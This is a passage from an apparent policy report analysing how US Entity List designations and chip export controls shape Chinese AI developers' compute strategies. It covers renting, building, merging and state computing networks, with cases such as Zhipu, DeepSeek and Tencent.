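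| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek | Part in the surveillance and repression of minorities in Xinjiang |
| October 2023 | Moore Threads, Biren | Development of advanced AI chips |
| January 2025 | Zhipu and nine related companies | Advancing military modernisation through AI research |
| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, several Inspur subsidiaries | AI, supercomputers or AI chips for customers with military ties |

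On the day it listed Zhipu, BIS also listed the chip designer Sophgo. Malay Mail explains that a chip made for Sophgo by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had ended up illegally in a Huawei AI processor.

The grounds for listing these firms concern armies, surveillance, sanctions and chips, and include no finding that any of the firms belongs to a national AGI programme. Because of these grounds, the list over-represents companies with ties to the Chinese state, which makes it harder to use as a test.

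### Comparing listed firms with their rivals

Country-wide controls affect all Chinese developers at once, so an analyst can't easily tell what those developers would have done without the controls. An Entity List designation applies only to named firms, so an analyst can compare those firms with unlisted competitors.

Suppose a listed developer rented 20% of its compute before its listing and 60% two years later, while an unlisted rival went from 20% to 45%. The general shortage and anything else that affected both firms would account for 25 percentage points of the listed firm's 40-point increase, and the listing would account for the other 15. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two firms would have changed by the same amount without the listing, and if the listing did not affect the unlisted firm's behaviour.

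Comparing a listed firm with an unlisted rival may overstate the listing's effect, because Washington picks firms with military customers and Beijing might have given such firms state-owned compute anyway. The comparison may also understate the effect if the rival fears being listed next and switches to domestic suppliers early. American suppliers may even cut off Chinese firms that aren't listed. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) cites work by Crosignani and colleagues, who found that after BIS restricted a Chinese customer, its American suppliers stopped exporting to Chinese companies altogether. Those companies then found new suppliers in China and in third countries.

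The penalty is also larger when the general controls are looser. Between Zhipu's listing in January 2025 and the H20 restriction that April, an unlisted developer could buy H20s without a licence and Zhipu could not. After April both needed one, so the gap shrank. It widened again in January 2026, when officials began to judge H200 applications case by case, because an application to supply a listed firm also has to satisfy the policy in that firm's entry. The gap narrowed again when Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026.

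### Why listings both encourage and discourage pooling

A listed firm that loses its American suppliers has to find compute in China. The obvious sources are Huawei and the state-owned data centres that run on domestic chips. These also serve other customers, so firms end up pooling compute through a common provider.

A listed firm is a risky partner for any company that still buys American goods. If the two share a cluster, the listed firm may count as a user of the American equipment delivered there, and the supplier would then need a licence that officials refuse by default. Suppose an unlisted cloud company would earn $80 million from hosting a listed developer but lose $300 million if its American suppliers stopped selling to it. It should agree only if it puts the chance of losing them below about 27%. A state-owned centre full of Ascend chips has much less to lose and can accept the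 developer.

Listings should therefore divide Chinese firms into two groups. Listed firms would pool with one another and with owners of domestic hardware, while internet companies with American supplies would avoid them. Merging with a listed laboratory would put a leading unlisted laboratory's American supplies at risk, so a chip shortage would be a poor explanation for such a merger while those supplies were worth having. Those supplies are worth less now that Nvidia isn't shipping.

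The deterrent is incomplete because it concerns American goods that reach the listed partner, and the list itself does not stop anyone buying from a listed firm. JD Cloud, for example, can plan a cluster around Moore Threads' chips even though Moore Threads has been on the list since 2023.

### Companies that listed firms own

Until September 2025, a listing covered only the named company and its branches. Legally distinct subsidiaries were not covered unless BIS named them too, which is why Zhipu's listing had to include separate companies in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. BIS worried that listed firms would found new companies faster than officials could list them.

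The affiliates rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 30 September 2025 with immediate effect, closes that route. It restricts any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed firms, directly or through other companies. The rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners and uses the strictest licensing policy that applies to any of them. In BIS's example, one listed company holds 35% of company C and another holds 15%, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of company D, the rule also covers D, although the two listed companies' combined economic interest in D is only 25%.

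A joint computing company would have to watch these percentages. If two listed developers took 25% each and an unlisted cloud provider took the remaining half, the new company could not buy American goods without a licence. If the cloud provider took 51%, the rule would not apply automatically, but BIS treats a large minority stake, or shared board members, as a warning sign that suppliers have to investigate. An exporter that gets the ownership wrong is liable even if the mistake was honest. If it can't work out the percentage, it must resolve the uncertainty, find an exemption or apply for a licence. Many exporters would probably prefer to sell to someone else than take on that work and risk.

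The restriction passes from owners to the companies they own. An unlisted company that bought a majority of Zhipu would not become restricted under this rule, although Zhipu would remain restricted. If the buyer merged Zhipu and its staff into its own legal entity, the buyer would presumably become restricted too.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, and it was to return automatically a year later. Shortly before that date, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) describes the extension as part of the trade truce between the two countries.

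As of early December 2026, the older standard applies, so a listed firm's majority stake in a company does not by itself extend the listing to that company. But anyone planning a joint data centre that will run for ten years has to allow for the suspended rule returning within weeks. The suspension probably helps existing subsidiaries, which can keep buying American goods for now, more than it helps new alliances.

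### Zhipu after its listing

Zhipu, or Z.ai, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University. The notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, took effect on 16 January 2025. In it, the government accuses Zhipu and its related companies of advancing China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", but gives no examples. Zhipu's entry covers all items subject to US export rules, with a presumption that licence applications will be denied. It has no footnote extending the restriction to further foreign-made goods.

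Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis, that the company had all the core technology it needed, and that it expected no substantial effect on its business (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*). A start-up that depends on investors' money would probably say this whether or not it was true.

Zhipu continued to raise money after it was added to the Entity List. Alibaba and Tencent were already investors, and in March 2025 state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in a total of roughly 1.8 billion yuan. The Entity listing may not explain this state funding, since Zhipu had state investors beforehand and Chinese cities compete to fund start-ups of all kinds. In January 2026 the company sold shares in Hong Kong for HK$4.35 billion, or about $555 million. Its revenue grew by 132% in 2025, its first year on the list, according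 to Reuters' *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (2026).

The same month, Zhipu announced that it had trained an image-generation model, GLM-Image, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Invezz's *China’s Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026) reports that the company called it the first leading Chinese model of its kind to complete training on domestic hardware. In March the chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that Zhipu was speeding up its use of Chinese chips because demand for computing had jumped since February. Liu and Osawa's *China’s AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* reports that Zhipu had also approached Chinese chip designers about a processor of its own, and its three sources named both demand and US export controls as constraints. None of this shows how much the listing itself contributed, because developers that are not on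 the list have been short of chips too.

Zhipu's largest reported step came in July 2026, when Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that the company had finished building a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it to train GLM models. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays the report and notes that the source did not name the chip supplier, though Zhipu's past training suggests the supplier is Huawei. Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*.

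The one-gigawatt figure is hard to reconcile with the others in the report. The same source told Bloomberg that Zhipu had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of power for each H100-equivalent. Even at that rate, 10,000 chips would draw 21 megawatts, about 2% of a gigawatt. Unless the clusters are far larger than the stated minimum, most of the site's capacity must still be without chips.

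How Zhipu could pay for the site is also unclear. At the cost per megawatt of xAI's Colossus, a full gigawatt would cost about $23 billion, some 40 times what Zhipu raised in Hong Kong. Chinese construction and chips may be cheaper, and Zhipu may have raised more money since, but another party probably bears much of the expense, perhaps a landlord, a chip supplier or a local government. The phrase "built or operates" leaves open who owns the clusters. The site would be an example of pooling if it belonged to a state-owned landlord that also served other developers, but if Zhipu owns it, Zhipu responded to the shortage by building alone.

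Zhipu's early claim that the listing would do it little harm has held up better than one might expect, at least in its revenue and funding, though it is unknown how much faster it would have grown with H20s in 2025. Chinese participants at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 named export controls and listings as their main grievance, and removal from the list as the goodwill gesture they wanted most. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* records that they presented removal as a small concession for Washington and highly symbolic for Beijing. They had an interest in calling the concession small, but the description fits a restriction that mostly overlaps with the general controls.

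### Hygon and Sugon

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) lists the server maker Sugon, citing the company's public acknowledgement that its computers had military users. An investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute owns part of Sugon. The document also lists Hygon, a chipmaker that once designed processors with the American company AMD, mainly because Sugon was then its majority owner. Officials thus extended listings through ownership six years before the affiliates rule, by naming each company.

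When the two firms announced their merger in May 2025, both already faced a presumption of denial for US export licenses, so merging would not have restricted either one further. If fear of taking on a partner's restrictions were the main obstacle to mergers among Chinese computing firms, this one should have been easy.

Hygon and Sugon gave industrial reasons for their merger. Hygon's chief executive promised a company that would combine chips, systems and software, and Sugon was already Hygon's largest customer (zhangxinyue, 2025). Li, in *Hygon–Sugon merger retools China's AI backbone with full-stack compute integration*, wrote that the deal was widely seen as fitting Beijing's agenda of consolidating computing infrastructure and speeding up self-reliance. Critics worried about Hygon's other customers, who would have had to buy processors from a competitor in the server market.

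Sugon's shareholders were to receive 0.5525 Hygon shares for each of their own. A fixed ratio is fair only while the two share prices stay in roughly the same proportion. For instance, if Hygon's shares had traded at 200 yuan and Sugon's at 120, a Sugon shareholder would have exchanged each 120-yuan share for Hygon stock worth 110.50 yuan.

The companies abandoned the plan in December 2025. Both cited a changed market, according to TrendForce's *China’s US$16.4B Chip Megamerger Collapses as Hygon and Sugon Call Off Deal* (2025), which cites the South China Morning Post. Neither company blamed US restrictions. Hygon expected its cooperation with Sugon to continue, according to Caixin Global. Caixin's *China’s Semiconductor M&A Spree Hits Snag on Valuation Clashes* (2025) groups the case with other Chinese chip deals that failed in volatile markets, largely because listed buyers and private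 sellers disagreed about price. This only partly fits Hygon and Sugon, because Sugon is itself listed in Shanghai.

If Beijing had urgently wanted the two firms under one management, it could have pressured Sugon's state shareholder, and a dispute over share prices would probably not have stopped the merger. The merger's failure is modest evidence that Beijing had not ordered it in 2025. It also shows that two firms under the same American restriction, with closely connected businesses and political favour, may still decide that merging isn't worthwhile.

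### What studies of listings have measured

Zhipu's growth is unusual if economists' estimates of the average effect of a listing are right. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, used the accounts of public and private Chinese firms from 2012 to 2024 to compare firms before and after listing with firms that BIS had not listed. They found that a listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, which can help to predict whether a company will survive. The average covers many industries, and it may overstate the losses because the researchers could not tell from the data whether a listed firm had moved business to a new, unlisted company.

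A firm that has lost more than half its revenue can afford less compute of its own and might welcome a partner, but if it remains solvent, it doesn't have to accept one. The survival explanation is strongest when a developer would otherwise fail, and the MITRE estimates provide little evidence that listings push the typical firm to that point.

Studies disagree more about research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* applies difference-in-differences to manufacturers traded on Chinese stock exchanges and finds that their research intensity rose by 16.58% in the year after they were added to the Entity List. Subsidies explain part of the rise, which was larger in state-owned firms. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* uses data from 2017 to 2022 on companies traded on mainland stock exchanges and also finds increases in research and patent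 applications. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched firms on the Entity List with similar firms not on it between 2015 and 2022 and found no increase in research spending or research intensity.

Some of the disagreement may come from measuring research by intensity, which usually means research spending divided by sales. If a firm's sales fell by 58% and its intensity rose by 16.58%, its research spending would have fallen by about half. The samples differ too much to combine these figures reliably, but a rise in intensity alone doesn't show that a listed firm is doing more research.

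A few studies come closer to measuring partnerships. Liu and Wen (2025), in *Does U.S. Entity List impel Chinese AI enterprises to exploratory innovation?*, examined 168 listed Chinese AI companies. Companies leaned more towards exploratory research if they were better able to draw knowledge from joint work with Chinese universities, and less if they relied on Western patents. This is a correlation among firms that were all on the list, so it can't show whether listing led any of them to work with universities. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* finds that innovation rose among firms on the Entity List and also among their Chinese suppliers and competitors, where state-owned companies led the improvement. State firms that step in as suppliers could later provide shared compute, but patent and citation data can't show whether they did.

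The closest evidence on mergers covers sanctions of all kinds, worldwide. *The impact of global sanctions on foreign direct investment* (2026) uses deals from 2006 to 2023 and finds about 50% fewer cross-border mergers and acquisitions from the sanctioning country into the sanctioned one. A Chinese firm that has lost potential foreign merger partners might look harder for a Chinese one, but the study does not cover domestic deals.

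In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied the sharing of code rather than compute. They measured how often developers copied public repositories of language-model code to work on them around major US policy events, including the country-wide chip controls. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per repository associated with China and by 0.012 per repository associated with the United States. Sharing finished models can prevent duplicate training runs without requiring anyone to share chips, so some of the pressure to pool compute may have led to open release instead.

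None of these studies measures compute pooling. That would require data on whose chips listed and unlisted developers used before and after a listing, which Chinese companies don't routinely publish. The Entity List offers the best available natural comparison for testing the survival explanation, but so far economists have used it to study patents, research budgets and revenue.

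## What Chinese AI developers have done about the shortage

Without data on who uses whose chips, analysts can test the survival explanation only against individual cases. If a chip shortage is pushing Chinese developers together, most of them would rent, because a tenant doesn't have to trust its competitors. Firms that cannot continue alone would merge, and strong rivals would rarely share a cluster. Developers' behavior in 2025 and 2026 largely fits these expectations. But several developers that were short of chips also did the opposite of pooling and set out to build large sites of their own.

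### Renting abroad

Tencent's lease from Oracle is its largest overseas lease with an American cloud provider. It covers about 100,000 chips in several South-East Asian data centres for five years and costs about $7 billion, with some 30% paid in advance (Dina, 2026, *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*). That works out to about $1.60 per chip per hour. Downing (2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*) put the hourly cost at 43% below standard rates for an H100. Neither company has said which chips Tencent is renting, so it is hard to tell whether the price is a bargain.

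Some of the chips Tencent rents may be in Oracle's data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that the site's Nvidia B200 and B300 chips had the computing power of 84,000 H100s in July, but does not link the site to Tencent. Each of these chips does more than twice the work of an H100, so the site would hold fewer than 42,000 of them. If Tencent is renting B200s or B300s, it needs at least two more sites of that size.

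Tencent appears to have made the decision itself, and it is paying for the new compute. Its free cash flow, the money left over after investment, was minus 13.8 billion yuan ($2.06 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, the first negative figure in more than a decade. A 30% advance on $7 billion would be $2.1 billion, enough to account for the shortfall if Tencent paid it in that quarter. Executives said the company would first use the compute to train larger versions of its own model, Hunyuan, and then to run them. Tencent's cloud business could later rent out the compute, which is the only step that would put other developers on the same machines.

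Tencent had made a similar arrangement before. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (December 2025) described contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with Datasection, a Japanese company that used to sell marketing services. The contracts ran through an intermediary and covered much of Datasection's first 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

ByteDance has gone further in having a supplier build for it. In March 2026, The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a South-East Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, was buying about 500 Nvidia systems for ByteDance's use. The systems would hold some 36,000 B200 chips and cost over $2.5 billion. Aolani was then operating hardware worth only about $100 million, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in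 Malaysia* (2026). Aolani is formally a cloud company, but because it is expanding about 25-fold for one customer, the site is close to a private ByteDance data centre. ByteDance also accounted for nearly 75% of the 2025 sales of Nscale, a British cloud firm, according to Nscale filings cited by Dina.

A chip shortage explains these deals well, since the Chinese companies rented chips they could not import. But the deals involve little pooling. Datasection, Aolani and Nscale each came to depend heavily on one Chinese customer. None of the deals, including Oracle's, is known to have combined the compute of two Chinese developers.

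Renting abroad may nonetheless add a great deal to China's AI compute. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be increasing the total by more than 60%. This is an estimate of what is possible and is not based on a count of leases. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, the future of such leases now depends on American licences.

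### Renting at home

Renting inside China involves more genuine pooling, because several developers use the same provider's machines. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 report by the American research firm Rhodium Group, covers 13 Chinese companies that are publicly traded or otherwise publish accounts. It describes AI laboratories such as Zhipu and MiniMax as major consumers of compute from the largest cloud companies, here Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The laboratories rent from these companies even though they compete with the companies' own models.

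China's compute rental business grew 62% year on year to 68 billion yuan (about $10 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, according to *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu that summarises Rhodium's study and adds other data. The total is not broken down by state and private providers, or by which customers rent from which providers.

State funding is common among companies that rent out compute. Huxiu estimates that the government has directly provided about 30% of equity investment in AI cloud companies since 2023. Rhodium's survey includes China's three big state-owned telecom operators. A developer that rents from one of them uses state-owned compute, but it may have chosen the provider for price or location. Zhipu's case is unclear for a different reason. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports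 Zhipu's statement that its GLM-5.3-Flash model ran on 100,000 domestic chips during a trial, but not who owned them.

Debt may concentrate this market further. In the first half of 2026, 54.3% of new computing-centre projects involved finance leases, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator pays for it over time. One company in Sichuan sold its GPUs to leasing companies, rented them back and used the cash to buy more. It went bankrupt, and 15 licensed leasing companies took direct losses in the second quarter. If lenders sell failed operators' chips to larger cloud companies, bad loans will leave compute with fewer companies, regardless of Beijing's views on AGI.

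### Building separate sites

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose cheap models became famous worldwide in early 2025, is short of compute and has chosen to build more capacity. The company says a lack of high-end computing power limits how many requests its 4-Pro model can handle. It expects to cut the model's price sharply once Huawei's newest systems arrive in quantity, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026).

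Bloomberg learned from unnamed sources that DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia and plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The chips would take up only part of the site, which may eventually draw about a gigawatt. Huawei can link up to 8,192 of the chips into one system, so DeepSeek would need at least 20 such systems.

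DeepSeek intends to use these chips for inference (running finished models for users) and has no current plans to train on them. An outside analyst who saw only the building and the number of chips could easily mistake the site for a giant training cluster. The site could still help DeepSeek's training indirectly, by freeing chips that now serve customers.

A shortage of advanced memory and other parts limits Huawei's output of the 950DT chip to hundreds of thousands this year, and DeepSeek's order may take more than a year to fill, according to iFeng's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). Huawei also has to supply other customers and is trying a few exports. The shortage therefore affects domestic chips too, and US limits on sales of advanced memory to China probably contribute to it.

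The wider shortage has the same cause. China Money Network puts the 2026 supply of Chinese-designed AI chips at 3.5 million, including about a million made abroad, and demand at more than five million. The comparison is rough because the totals combine chips of very different power. Some buyers are coping with the shortage without a partner by turning to weaker Nvidia products. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million units of an upcoming workstation processor, for delivery after 2026.

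DeepSeek is raising its own money for the expansion. Notes from an investor meeting, widely circulated in China, describe a first outside funding round of about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) and a second of the same size. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reports that, according to the notes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, hopes to spend the money within half a year. Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) reports that by October the company was seeking at least $12 billion, and perhaps as much as $15 billion, with Tencent's backing.

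If both rounds succeed, DeepSeek will have raised about $20 billion or more. That would not quite pay for a full gigawatt at the American cost per megawatt, which put Zhipu's gigawatt site at about $23 billion, though building in China is cheaper. Tencent's shareholding from the round gives it a claim on the profits of DeepSeek, a competitor, but does not by itself let either company use the other's chips.

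Other developers are also raising money and building capacity separately. Zhipu is building a gigawatt-scale site too. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, raised about $7.5 billion in 2026. In July, MiniMax set out to raise HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) through shares and convertible bonds for infrastructure and model development (Hsiao, 2026). Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March, up from 86 billion the year before, largely in cloud computing and data centres (BOFIT, 2026). In August, Alibaba announced a plan to sell HK$80 billion of new shares, mostly to invest in AI.

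These companies could have saved on buildings, engineers and network design by pooling their money in one site. They didn't, which suggests they value control of their own chips more than those savings.

### Sharing software but not chips

On 17 November 2026 the AI company SenseTime released the model SenseNova Loop-9B. More than ten Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Hygon and Moore Threads, had already adapted their products to run it. Chen calls this "Day 0" adaptation, because support is ready on the day of release.

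Chips differ in how they carry out a language model's calculations, arrange their memory and divide work among processors, so engineers have to rewrite the model's basic routines, called operators, for each kind of chip. They also have to adjust the compiler, which turns the model's code into instructions for the hardware. This work lets the model run on another kind of chip, but it does not give SenseTime access to a chipmaker's computers or require chipmakers to connect their machines to one another.

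The model is also small enough to run without a shared cluster. If "9B" means nine billion parameters, as it usually does, the model takes up 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. One Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, enough for eight copies, not counting the working memory each needs.

The chipmakers have a commercial reason to do this work, since few customers will buy a chip that cannot run popular models. At least five of the participants, including SenseTime, are on the Entity List and have little American supply left to lose by working together.

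Adapting models to run on different chips could make pooling easier later. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, says the difficulty of moving models between different chips is a major obstacle to using AI compute flexibly. A developer whose model runs on several kinds of chip can rent capacity wherever it is available. For now this applies mainly to inference, because training a very large model also requires fast links among thousands of chips.

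JD Cloud's planned cluster of 100,000 Moore Threads GPUs is closer to shared compute, because companies from many industries could use the same machines. But its two organisers are a cloud provider and its chip supplier, not rival model developers. They have an ordinary business reason to work together, since Moore Threads needs customers and JD Cloud needs chips.

No publicly known arrangement puts the chips of two leading rival developers under joint control, though two of them could share a training cluster without announcing it.

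### Mergers, exits and new competitors

TMTPost's *无人再议AI六小龙*, published in August 2026, describes what happened to six Chinese start-ups that once seemed likely to produce a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January, and Moonshot and StepFun were preparing to do the same. Baichuan gave up general models in April 2025 to concentrate on medicine, over the objections of nearly all its co-founders. 01.AI stopped training its own large models and turned to business services.

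None of the six had merged with another. 01.AI came closest when much of its training staff moved to Alibaba, but it remained independent and now plans to sell shares in Hong Kong in 2027.

01.AI's finances help explain why it retreated from frontier training. Without large training runs, the company costs a little over 200 million yuan a year to operate, and it had revenue of 250 million yuan in 2025. Zhipu, which continued frontier training, lost 4.7 billion yuan that year on revenue of 724 million. A start-up that cannot fund such losses may need to stop frontier training even if chips are plentiful. Its exit also frees compute and engineers for the remaining developers, so the industry can become more concentrated without any agreement to pool compute.

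No merger between leading Chinese model developers was publicly known by early December 2026, and news from the autumn suggested that they were staying separate. Huxiu's November figures still showed separate AI revenue for ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek, and MiniMax released another model of its own in December. The largest attempted merger in Chinese computing was between two hardware companies, Hygon and Sugon, and it had failed a year earlier.

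New competitors are also arriving. The three large companies that Osawa described as entering the model race appear to be the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the game studio miHoyo. Peng lists smaller newcomers, including a $200 million laboratory founded by a former ByteDance intern and a start-up by Hu Han, a former engineer on Tencent's Hunyuan. Manus, which makes AI agents, raised more than $500 million in its first funding round since separating from Meta.

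Each newcomer that trains its own model needs chips that an existing developer might have used. A severe shortage should discourage newcomers, so those that enter either can get enough compute or think their own model is worth the high price. A government gathering compute for one programme would have reason to stop them, but the Chinese government apparently hasn't done so yet.

### A shortage of chips or of money

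The survival explanation concerns firms that cannot get chips. Firms that can get chips but cannot afford them may also rent, look for a rich partner or give up training. Export controls are only part of the reason these firms cannot afford chips, and the problem would remain if Washington lifted the controls.

A shortage of chips and a shortage of money show up differently in company accounts. A firm that lacks chips has unspent cash and invests less than it wants to, while a firm that lacks money runs out of cash when suppliers still have chips to sell. Rhodium Group found both shortages within two years. Tencent's investment trended lower during 2025 because it had difficulty obtaining AI chips. Alibaba was better placed because it can produce its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad.

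In 2026 more chips became available from both SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and Nvidia. Rhodium expects the 13 companies' AI investment to rise by 103% this year, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. With more chips available, money became the more pressing limit for these companies.

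Logan Wright, who wrote the study with Endeavour Tian, told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). Revenue from AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's investment. But the study appeared in September, before Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China and the rule on remote access. Rhodium had warned that access to chips could close later in the year. Its forecast of $193 billion in investment for 2027 may now be too high, and chips may again be the tighter limit for companies with cash.

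Large companies can borrow more easily than start-ups. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks in September. The median interest rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8% in 2025, while the five largest American cloud companies paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. Chinese banks like data centres as collateral, but a start-up whose main asset is its researchers has little to pledge, so it has to sell shares.

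Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion from private investors in all of 2025. This probably explains why so many developers could plan their own infrastructure at the same time. But Chinese AI start-ups raised only about $16 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion.

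The money may not last. The STAR 50, a Shanghai index of technology shares, fell by 43% between late July and late November. Liang Wenfeng has said of DeepSeek, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." If share prices stay low, some laboratories will have to rent compute, sell themselves or stop competing. An analyst who counts only chips could wrongly attribute this to export controls.

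The state has not filled this gap. Since 2023, government funds and investment platforms have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and mostly state-owned banks have supplied another 14%, but private investors have provided most of the money for models and applications. Rhodium expects further state investment to go mainly to chips. A laboratory that runs out of cash is therefore more likely to turn to Alibaba or Tencent than to the state.

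### What the record supports

| Response | Best-documented cases | Basis | Role of the chip shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | Tencent, ByteDance | Mostly unnamed sources; Nscale's filings | Strong: these chips were not on sale in China |
| Renting at home | Zhipu, MiniMax | Rhodium's survey; market statistics | Probably strong, but lack of money is an equally good reason |
| Building alone | DeepSeek, Zhipu | Unnamed sources; fundraising documents | Explains the choice of domestic chips, not the choice to build separately |
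| Sharing a cluster | JD Cloud and Moore Threads | Press report of a plan | Plausible, but rival developers are not known to be involved |
| Merging | None between leading developers | Press coverage; company statements | No case to explain; 01.AI's retreat fits a shortage of money better |

Wide coverage of a deal is weak evidence that it has been confirmed. Coverage of the Oracle lease goes back to one Financial Times report, which relied on two unnamed people, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. There is some support in Tencent's accounts, where Rhodium found about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter, more than three times the reported advance to Oracle, but Oracle is not identified as the recipient. In the Datasection case, Nvidia, Tencent and Datasection did not immediately respond to Benzinga's questions.

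The reports on DeepSeek warrant more caution because its data centre is unfinished and the company was raising money when the plans became public, and people seeking investors have a reason to describe large plans. At least until Huawei delivers the 160,000 chips, the evidence that DeepSeek has a solution is weaker than the evidence of a shortage, which comes from the company's own complaint about scarce compute.

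## Pooling that US restrictions do not explain

Chinese developers have mostly kept their chips separate, but the Chinese state is trying to pool the country's compute by connecting data centres into a national network. Officials began the project before Washington restricted AI chips. The survival explanation therefore can't account for why it began, but ordinary industrial policy can. Governments steer investment towards the regions, industries and suppliers they favour, so the state may pool compute because western China has cheap electricity or because Chinese chipmakers need customers.

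### Computing power as public works

In April 2026 China's leadership confirmed the computing network as one of six national infrastructure networks, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The other five are for water, electricity, telecommunications, logistics and underground urban pipes. On 30 July, according to 每日经济新闻's *中共中央政治局：扎实推进“六张网”规划建设 深入实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026), the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, mentioned the six networks alongside measures to expand domestic demand. It discussed "AI Plus", the campaign to spread AI through the economy, separately.

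The planned spending also looks like spending on public works. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that new direct investment in computing is expected to total 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced the figure at a briefing, but 刘 (2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, attributes the estimate to unnamed outside institutions. The figures given at the same briefing for underground pipes and the power grid were about 5 trillion yuan and more than 5 trillion yuan. A government that had put AGI above its other goals would probably not plan to spend more on underground pipes than on computing.

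AI is still one of the reasons for the programme. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) says competition with the United States over AI has made infrastructure a strategic priority. It also lists flood control, food security and construction work during a property slump as reasons.

Local governments add their own incentives. Provincial and city officials win promotion by delivering visible results in industries the central government favours, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Many cities therefore issue computing vouchers, which typically repay 30% to 60% of what a developer spends renting compute. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million.

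Vouchers can produce pooling even when chips are plentiful. Suppose a start-up could do a year's work on its own machines for $200,000, or rent the same capacity in a shared data centre for $300,000. It would buy the machines, but a voucher for 40% of the rent would cut the rental cost to $180,000 and make renting the cheaper option. The NDRC first encouraged vouchers nationally in December 2023, after the chip controls, so the chip shortage may have made them more attractive to officials. But the start-up would make the same choice without a shortage.

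The national network pools less computing than its name suggests. Its main product so far is a marketplace with more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 service providers and more than 2,000 computing products. Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, described three stages in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). In the first, about 70% complete, officials enter the country's computing resources in a database that updates in real time. In the second, over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate tasks among selected participants, at first within companies or between firms that already cooperate. The third, in which work moves freely among providers, could take "one or two decades".

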